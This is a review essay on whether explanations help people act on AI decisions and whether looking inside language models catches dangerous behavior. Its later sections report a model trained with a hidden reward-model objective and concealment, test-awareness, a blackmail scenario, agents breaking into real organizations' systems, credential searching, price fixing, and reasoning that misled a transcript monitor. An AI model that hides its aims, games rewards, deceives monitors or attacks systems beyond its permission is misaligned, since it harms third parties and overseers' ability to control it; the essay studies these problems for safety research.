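A faithful explanation is no use to someone who can't act on it. Someone refused a loan may want to spot an error, change their situation or appeal, while a doctor or loan officer who gets advice from a model has to decide whether to follow it. Many experiments on explanations have measured things like how much people trusted the model, which are easier to measure than whether people could act on the explanation.

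### Trust, understanding and better decisions

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how confident they are in a model. They can measure understanding by asking people to predict the model's output. Decisions improve if people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied all three in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In their first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. Some saw the model's calculation, a weighted sum much like the lender's points formula, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but the two versions' predictions matched for nearly every apartment.

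People who saw the two-feature calculation were the best at predicting the model's output. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who had the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow the model any more closely, even though they would have done better on average by copying it.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see that figure corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. The researchers suspected that all the numbers distracted people from the strange floor plan. In a later experiment they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared.

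The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, and estimating apartment prices is very different from making a medical diagnosis. Still, the experiment shows that people can understand a model better, and say they trust it more, without making better decisions.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, people who got no explanation scored 5.26 on a seven-point scale of intention to appeal. Those who learned how the AI worked scored 4.46, and those who learned how it had reached its recommendation scored 4.33. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22.

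The researchers think explanations can make such rulings seem more legitimate. But a drop in appeals is good only if the people who give up would have lost anyway. Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and 600 would appeal without an explanation. Two quite different explanations could each reduce the number of appeals to 450.

| | Appeals by the 200 wrongly decided against | Appeals by the other 800 | All appeals |
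|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Explanation that helps people judge the ruling | 180 | 270 | 450 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 90 | 360 | 450 |

Researchers can't distinguish between the last two rows using an average intention to appeal. They would have to vary whether the ruling was right and see who still wanted to appeal.

Two results suggest that much of the explanations' effect in the Dublin study came from reassurance. A general account of how the AI works gives people little evidence about whether a particular ruling is correct, yet it lowered their intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an account of the recommendation itself. Feeling respected also accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can make people feel respected whether or not it has decided their case correctly. The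 study therefore seems to offer stronger evidence that explanations made people less willing to contest rulings than that they gave people good reason to accept them. However, people who imagine a ruling may react differently from people who have actually lost money or custody of a child.

Courts without AI show a similar pattern. In *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a study of 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases, those who felt fairly treated at their hearing trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. An earlier study, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and that a hearing and a more interpretable decision both narrow the gap.

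People's opinion of a system also depends heavily on whether its decision went their way. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer found that a favorable outcome was the strongest single predictor of how fair and trustworthy they thought an AI system was. If a company surveys all its customers about its explanations, the results may therefore mostly reflect how many of them it approved.

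### Advice on how to get a different result

Counterfactual explanations should be the most useful kind for a borrower who plans to reapply. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarizes studies in which people generally found them more actionable than lists of important features, especially after an unfavorable decision. But a counterfactual that doesn't fit the person's needs may be worse than a list. A retired applicant can't act on advice to earn €15,000 more, but could check a list of factors for mistakes.

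Software often picks the counterfactual that changes the input least. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) compares such measures with what people prefer, in a pilot with 20 online workers and a two-day study in which 41 people considered realistic credit applications. In the resulting model, people first rule out changes they find unacceptable, then compare the rest by how far each is from their present situation, giving some changes more weight than others. Before generating advice, a lender could therefore ask applicants which changes they would consider. Other studies in the 2026 summary suggest that people prefer personalized plans and are more satisfied when they can state their preferences.

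All of this concerns what people like. A borrower may consider the advice to clear a card debt very actionable but never manage to do it, or may clear the debt and find that the lender has since changed its model.

Spotting a mistake in the model is harder still. If a borrower's correct intuition conflicts with an explanation, this shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the borrower's case. Freiesleben and colleagues add that people's intuitions are regularly wrong, in which case the conflict shows nothing about the decision. Borrowers can find mistakes in their own data much more easily, since they can recognize a false entry without knowing anything about the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that contesting a decision also depends on conditions such as legal safeguards, so the borrower still needs someone who is obliged to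 listen and able to change the result.

### Clinicians and a model built to be wrong

Ghassemi and her colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods were unlikely to help a doctor decide about an individual patient. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) that tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients they got advice from a standard model, and for others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the advice.

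Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points the clinicians had lost with the biased model. That difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is also possible.

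The explanations revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who read them correctly had good reason to ignore the advice, but the explanations did not help the people who saw them.

Later work mostly agrees. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviews, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. Because the heat map came last, practice could explain part of that small gain.

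The same review describes a trial that shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanation methods, and counterfactual images did significantly better than the other two on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and the results don't show that counterfactual images would help doctors make fewer mistakes.

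In some settings, performance figures may work as well as explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which 121 participants diagnosed strep throat remotely. With a conventional prediction rule, they identified only 10% of the patients who had it. With AI advice, they identified 60 to 62%, whether the advice came with the model's performance figures, the contribution of each symptom, or similar past cases. The performance figures did as well as the explanations on this measure, although the title refers only to explainable AI. This result supports London's view that doctors mainly need to know how reliable a tool is.

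Other studies are more favorable to explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* finds that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, although they occasionally made clinicians accept more wrong advice. More experienced clinicians, who have less to gain from the AI's help, trusted it less, so trust was roughly appropriate across the group. It was not appropriate case by case, because clinicians often couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones.

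*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. One of the 11 varied whether the advice was correct and found that explanations improved overall performance, meaning that clinicians accepted more of the correct advice or rejected more of the incorrect advice. But three of the 11 also found some overreliance, particularly when the explanation was very reassuring or the clinician was short of time. Hospitals should therefore expect the failure Jabbour found, though it doesn't happen in every case.

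### How much explanations add for people who oversee AI

The AI Act expects the people who oversee a high-risk system to notice when it malfunctions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed options. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure means that the average person given an explanation did better than about 54% of those given advice without one, where 50% would mean no difference.

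Even this effect may be overstated, since it was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, though the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. A borrower can still benefit from a counterfactual, because these participants were trying to classify cases correctly, not to get a loan.

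A small average gain in accuracy can also hide a loss in oversight. Suppose an AI system gives a loan officer yes-or-no advice on 1,000 applications and is right about 900. Without explanations, the officer follows 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, and so decides 720 + 60 = 780 cases correctly. Persuasive explanations raise those rates to 90% and 70%. The officer now decides 810 + 30 = 840 cases correctly, but catches only 30 of the system's 100 errors, half as many as before. If the officer's job is to catch those errors, the explanations have made the officer worse at it.

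Conversational explanations can increase this risk. A fluent assistant that answers every question could easily leave a loan officer feeling better informed than they are. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that people who used explanation interfaces relied too much on the AI, partly because their understanding improved and their trust grew. People who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered made better decisions with the AI, so it may be important to test what people have understood instead of asking them.

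Cau and Spano compared explanations of single outputs with explanations of the whole model in two tasks, approving loans and screening job candidates. In both tasks, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor. An overseer may therefore pay more attention to "95% sure" than to the reasons given with it, which is a problem if the system is confident but wrong.

Some overseers hardly use the advice. *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews research on tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court, and concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. A better explanation of the score won't help defendants much if the judge pays little attention to it.

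### Designs that helped

The apartment experiments suggest two inexpensive changes. One is to warn people about unusual cases, which a lender could do automatically by comparing each application with past ones. The other is to have people make their own estimate before they see the model's. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this with 1,000 new participants, those who saw the calculation corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the warning because it compares separate experiments.

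*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tests another design, using language models to help people report illegal online content. Conventional explanations justify the AI's suggestion, while this design, called Evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves the choice to the person. Mistakes by the AI made people less accurate at identifying the relevant legal provision, but the drop was significantly smaller with Evaluative AI, although the benefit depended on the type of mistake. Evaluative AI didn't reliably improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and when the AI made no mistake, people decided more slowly with it than with conventional explanations. The extra time would matter on a platform that handles thousands of reports a day, but it seems reasonable for a decision about a loan or a diagnosis.

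An explanation can also address the specific mistake people are supposed to avoid. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in an experiment on parole.

Feedback may matter more than any of these. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants the right answer after each case. In the typical study, people saw about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no way to find out whether the AI was right.

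People and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone when people got explanations but no feedback. They scored 0.30 above it when people got both, though the range of plausible values for that figure includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience which ones to believe. But no study in the set randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

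If the pattern holds, it is a problem for credit decisions, because loan officers never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could create some feedback by planting files with wrong scores, as an authority might do to test oversight, and later telling the officer which scores were wrong.

### Trials that would count corrected errors

*Nuffield Foundation's AI and justice* (2026) found no study of what happens to people whose cases go through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system. In the evaluations it reviewed, the staff who operate the tools reported on time saved and satisfaction. Most of the experiments above similarly did not test whether an explanation helped the people affected, such as refused borrowers, get anything put right.

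A large lender could run a field trial to test whether fuller explanations help people act. It would randomly send refused applicants either its usual letter or one that also lists the data the lender used, says what would have had to be different for approval, and includes a form for disputing errors. Both letters would give at least the explanation the law requires. Over the next year, the lender would count corrected records, successful appeals and later applications that it approved in each group. Independent reviewers would also check a random sample of refusals, including some that nobody appealed, so that the lender could distinguish people who rightly accepted a refusal from people who gave up on a good case.

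Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of refused applicants have an error in their file, and the new letter raises the share of them who get it corrected from 10% to 20%. Corrections would rise from 2 to 4 per 1,000 letters, and the lender would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Dublin study had 859 participants in total, but a national lender could easily reach the required number.

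In Europe, the trial should also vary whether people have to request an explanation or get one automatically. If 1,000 people have a mistake in their file and 5% of them request an explanation, even a perfect one can help only 50. If the lender sends all 1,000 an explanation that only one person in five can use, it could help 200. Much of the research on explanations is about improving their quality, but a lender might correct more errors by sending everyone a mediocre one.

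Hospitals and lenders could randomly assign whole teams of doctors or loan officers to work with or without explanations for several months, and include cases where the AI's advice is known to be wrong. They would count how many errors each team caught and how often it rejected correct advice, and report the two numbers separately.

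## Does looking inside a model catch dangerous behavior that tests miss?

Researchers have tested auditors of language models by training a flaw into a model and asking the auditors to find it. But a planted flaw may be quite unlike an unintended one, so audits of commercial models and investigations of real incidents matter more, even though their results are harder to interpret.

### A planted objective

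In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, report that it first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 mistaken preferences that all reward models were said to share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of answers that send people to a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

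Four teams investigated the model without knowing about its hidden aim. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (which break internal activity into separate concepts), prompts designed to elicit signs of the aim, and searches of the training data.

The teams that could see the model's internals could also search the data, so their three successes may not have come from looking inside. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success depended crucially on the data. They cite a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, in which AI agents did the auditing. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents, so the autoencoder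 may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

### Automated auditors

For their own benchmark, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained all their tools on ordinary text only. They built the auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the 2025 game. The agent could question the flawed model and, depending on the run, search training data or use a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, the tool that turns activity into sentences. A run succeeded only if the agent's report went beyond listing odd habits and established that the model knew of its graders' errors as a documented phenomenon.

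| Training data the agent could search | Adding a natural language autoencoder | Adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Success rose | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In the last row, the agents hardly needed help because they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse because they expected the flaw to come from later training and mostly looked there. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting chocolate to the other habits. The natural language autoencoder helped agents make that connection, though it didn't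 significantly increase the number of habits they found.

Even a success rate of 12–15% can be useful, because agents are cheap to rerun. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 runs would find the answer at least once 94% of the time, compared with 46% at a rate of 3%. But about 17 of the 20 reports would be wrong, and someone would have to work out which ones to believe. The benchmark also had only one target model, which did have the behavior the agents were looking for, so it can't show how often they would wrongly report that behavior in a model without it.

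The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer contained activity related to reward-model bias, and they trained the tool on that layer. When they trained it on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual preferences but not the reward models behind them. An auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is won't know which layer to train the tool on.

There are other reasons to expect a planted flaw to be easier to find than a natural one. The planted flaw had a name, a set of documents that described it, and a single cause behind dozens of habits. A flaw that arises in ordinary training may have none of these. Anthropic later traced one such flaw, a habit of reasoning toward convenient conclusions, through the training of several models. It found mild forms in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes and never identified a root cause. But the model with the planted flaw was also trained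 to conceal it. Many natural flaws won't come with such training, so some of them may be easier to find once somebody looks in the right place. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

### Audits before release

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still the clearest case in which internal access changed the result of a safety test, because its misbehavior appeared only once Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed its recognition of tests. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that the method was crude and needed just one pair of prompts, one saying that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. After the intervention, the researchers found the misbehavior with an ordinary behavioral test, not by reading it in the model's internal activity.

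Such results might arise because disturbing a model's activity in any direction makes it behave worse, so researchers need to compare the chosen direction with random ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a small experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Steering its activity from "reward" toward "penalty" produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. This supports the idea that the direction represented what the researchers thought it did. However, small changes to the prompt altered the original behavior, which did not seem to replicate in the public version of the model.

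The audit of Opus 4.6 also looked for suspicion that the model never put into words. One scenario tests whether the model resorts to blackmail when it discovers that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But the description of its activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

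To measure this more widely, the team picked 50 random points in each response, generated a description of the activity at each one, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model never voiced suspicion on 7 of those 10. Anthropic reports that 16% of responses were flagged on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations that users had allowed it to study.

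These figures are informative because they can be compared with those from real conversations. Suppose that 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, independently of each other. With 50 descriptions per response, the team would flag about 40% of responses from a model with no suspicions. So, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn, the 26% figure does not mean that the model suspected a test in a quarter of cases. When they steered the model toward or away from awareness of being tested, the flagged share rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried, which is good evidence that the readings track something real. But these experiments measured suspicion, not misbehavior, so they don't show whether Opus 4.6 would have behaved worse if it had believed the test scenarios were real.

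The method also missed suspicion that was explicit in the model's text. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than simply reading the text did. The descriptions didn't include the suspicion even right next to a sentence that expressed it.

Internal evidence can also clear a model. In another test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which might look like deception. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had gone back to its own answer, with signs of deception appearing only when it gave the number. A second method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this account. In a third case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed it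 treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, which led the team to faulty training data. Someone who saw only the outputs would probably not have known why either behavior occurred.

The newest system cards give more reason to look inside models, but they don't show that the evidence found there is good enough. Lindsey cites Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

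### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. On July 30, Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents. In each, the company had told a model to attack a fictional target in a sealed environment, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible, and the model had broken into a real organization's systems.

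This review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and it missed some. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January, about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

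On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic made all four discoveries by searching text. Internal tools could hardly have replaced that search, because a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (word fragments) for every piece of activity it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Each of these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so someone has to pick out a suspicious passage before using the tool.

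### What internal analysis added about motives

In July Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. By then it had questioned the models, examined their activity, and re-run them from various points in the transcripts with the evidence changed.

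| | What the model wrote | What re-running it showed | What its activity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Signs that the target was real changed what it wrote but not what it did | Weak signs of unspoken doubt |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, until it recognized a real company and stopped | It usually carried on with the attack | Weak signs of making excuses to continue |
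| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Signs that it had no permission mostly stopped it | Nothing reported |

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. During the incident, it clearly treated a result as evidence that it was on the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When researchers showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. Researchers also re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted against the target in about 45% of re-runs with or without that evidence. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that the target was on the public internet.

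The UK institute found something similar when it replayed its own incident. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

The internal evidence for Mythos 5 is much weaker. Anthropic used a tool that scores how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity that normally comes before a given word. The tool detected words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated and at 8.2% in comparable sentences, so about seven in ten of the detections in the first group would have occurred anyway. The natural language autoencoder gave a "this is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested it. That figure would be more informative alongside the figure from tests that really were simulated,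 where every such signal would be false.

According to some descriptions, the model was also building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this could be an innocent description of the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. The research model's results are slightly better on this point. The signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which that model wrote that it would not attack a real target and then carried on with its task. Anthropic found no reliable signal in the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

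Anthropic calls its evidence from inside the models weak and inconclusive by itself, and says it trusts their written reasoning and answers to questions more because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Its conclusion that the models reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly rests mainly on what they wrote, did and answered, and on the re-runs, none of which requires looking inside a model. The internal evidence also supports that conclusion. This is useful because a model that misreports its beliefs could mislead anyone who only reads its output or questions it, but it is far from demonstrating a motive. In September Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently.

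### Whether anything would have given a warning

Anthropic's pre-release checks did not show that its models would behave this badly. The company had already used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It had also seen milder forms of the same faults, such as when Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials and when Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation.

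Yet it seems a better behavioral test could have filled the gap. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When it built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures call for caution because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models were right when they concluded that the situation was fake. Still, once someone had thought of the situation, the problem could be found without looking inside Mythos 5.

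Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents as they happened. One that reads transcripts would probably have missed Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that reads internal activity might be harder to mislead, though nobody has shown this for these cases.

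Anthropic ran probes, small classifiers that detect a given property, over the models' actions. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many before the model had reached the internet. But these probes look for hacking, which was the assigned task. A probe that responds equally to permitted and forbidden attacks can stop both, so Anthropic turns such classifiers off during security tests. Catching these incidents would have required a probe for something narrower, such as the model's doubt about whether it had permission, and it isn't clear that anyone could train one reliably.

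### Where the tools fall short

In 2025, Google DeepMind found that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes also read a model's internal activity, so the result counts against sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train, and not against looking inside models, though people often cite it as a defeat for interpretability. Detecting a model's own intent is harder than detecting a user's, because researchers can label harmful prompts far more easily than they can label real cases of a model concealing something.

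The later evidence mostly fits Nanda's view that sparse autoencoders are best kept for discovering the unexpected. The auditing benchmark is a partial exception, because its task was to discover something unknown and sparse autoencoders still didn't help.

Tools that describe a model's activity in words can fail in another way, by making false claims. When Opus 4.6 read the opening of a poem about a carrot, the description of its activity quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not fix them. They also deleted claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction of the activity from the description became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was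 too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

The researchers' rules of thumb, such as trusting general themes and repeated claims, come from checking the descriptions' claims about the *input text*, and may not hold for claims about a model's suspicions or plans. A model may also be unable to describe some things at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that other internal methods can detect.

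The broadest doubt comes from outside Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, in a review for METR titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim is correct, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

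This review was fairly light, drawing only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. The doubt applies to all of Anthropic's methods together, so it can't be read as a judgment of interpretability in particular. But if a low-risk finding depends mostly on what models can't yet do, it will weaken as they improve, unless the methods for detecting misalignment improve too.

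Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't claim that looking inside a model has caught dangerous behavior that tests missed. Lindsey does not yet consider the team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

### A trial on faults that nobody planted

None of this evidence shows how much access to a model's internals, by itself, helps in finding a fault that arose unintentionally. In the 2025 game, access to internals came with access to data. In the audits and incident investigations, the same people used all the methods together and knew the results of each.

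A blind trial could separate the effects of internal access and training data. The organizers would collect versions of models with faults that emerged in ordinary training, along with versions that have no known fault. They would randomly assign auditors to get internal access, training data, both or neither, and give every group the same time and computing power. Each auditor would report what is wrong with the model, if anything, and how sure they are. Reviewers who don't know which group a report came from would count the faults found and the false alarms.

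The choice of faults could easily bias the result. Including the version that answered in Russian would favor internal access, because an internal tool had already helped to explain that fault. The organizers should use faults that people discovered without internal tools, such as the break-ins. They should also follow up on apparent false alarms before counting them against the auditor, since a model with no known fault may have an unknown one. AI auditors must not have read about the cases, and newer models may recognize the Mythos 5 transcript because Anthropic has published it.

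Auditors could avoid that problem by working on unreleased models. Before each release, one group with access to the model's internals and one without would each seal a list of the harmful behaviors they expect. A year later, the organizers would compare the lists with the incidents that had occurred. This would be slower, but nobody could know the answers in advance.

If internal access raised the success rate from 3% to 15%, roughly as it did in the auditing benchmark, a trial would need about 85 audits per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI agents could run that many quickly. Finding enough faults to test is harder. Auditing one model 85 times would mostly show how easy that model's fault is to find, so a convincing trial would need dozens of different faults. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and the company sees the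 same two failings in them. Several developers would have to contribute cases and keep old versions of their models available, including those with embarrassing faults.

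## Do duties to explain help or hinder the search for dangerous behavior?

Many laws require companies to explain their decisions, though none requires developers to hand over faulty models for a trial like this. These duties to explain might draw money and attention away from the search for dangerous behavior, pay for part of it, or hardly affect it.

### A compliant letter and a false sense of safety

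Credit law requires lenders to explain individual refusals, so they buy tools that do that. A bank could spend years improving its letters without coming across the hidden employer rule, since the letters are accurate either way. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, discusses the AI Act's transparency duties using a definition of explainability from an international report on software testing: the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". A company could do very well by that definition on every result it checks and know nothing about the rest.

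This matters more because not everyone understands the limits. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, objects that companies often cite explainability as their only argument that they comply with the law. *An uninterpretable right* calls rights to explanation reassuring but misleading, because legal explanations are supposed to give causes and justify the decision, and most machine learning systems can't meaningfully do either. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* challenges the belief that explainable AI is the same as safe AI. A board that is told a model is explainable may never ask whether anyone has searched it for hidden rules.

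A duty to explain could also change what models do. Suppose a company trains a language model to screen job candidates, rewarding it both for picking good candidates and for giving reasons that reviewers like. Using candidates' postcodes improves the picks, which earns 2 points, but reviewers take off 5 points whenever the reasons mention a postcode. The model then scores −3 if it uses postcodes and mentions them, 0 if it ignores them, and +2 if it uses them without mentioning them. Training will therefore favor concealment, much as it did when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning.

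Human reviewers can have a similar effect on the choice of tools. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which experts trusted explanations that matched what they already knew, while laypeople's trust depended more on how well an explanation matched the model. A bank that asks its credit experts to choose between explanation tools may end up with the one that best matches their existing views.

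### What the search could gain

Supporters of the duties can reply that few companies would examine their models closely if they never had to account for them. A lender that must give accurate reasons for its decisions can't lawfully rely on a model that nobody in the company understands well enough to give those reasons. It has to keep records and hire people who know how models go wrong, and some of what those people learn may be useful elsewhere.

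In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) extend this argument beyond regulators to insurers, certifiers and large customers, who could demand evidence about a model's internals. They want developers to build in "audit hooks", which would keep permanent records linking each output to the internal computation behind it. A regulator could use the records to check a model's decision rules against discrimination law, and an insurer could search them for known patterns of deception.

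Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also expect one group's demands to help another. A doctor who complains about unreliable explanations may lead engineers to a fault, and compliance requirements may push developers to fix it. They also question whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions, or can check it for hidden triggers by testing only its outputs. They argue that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is optimizing for.

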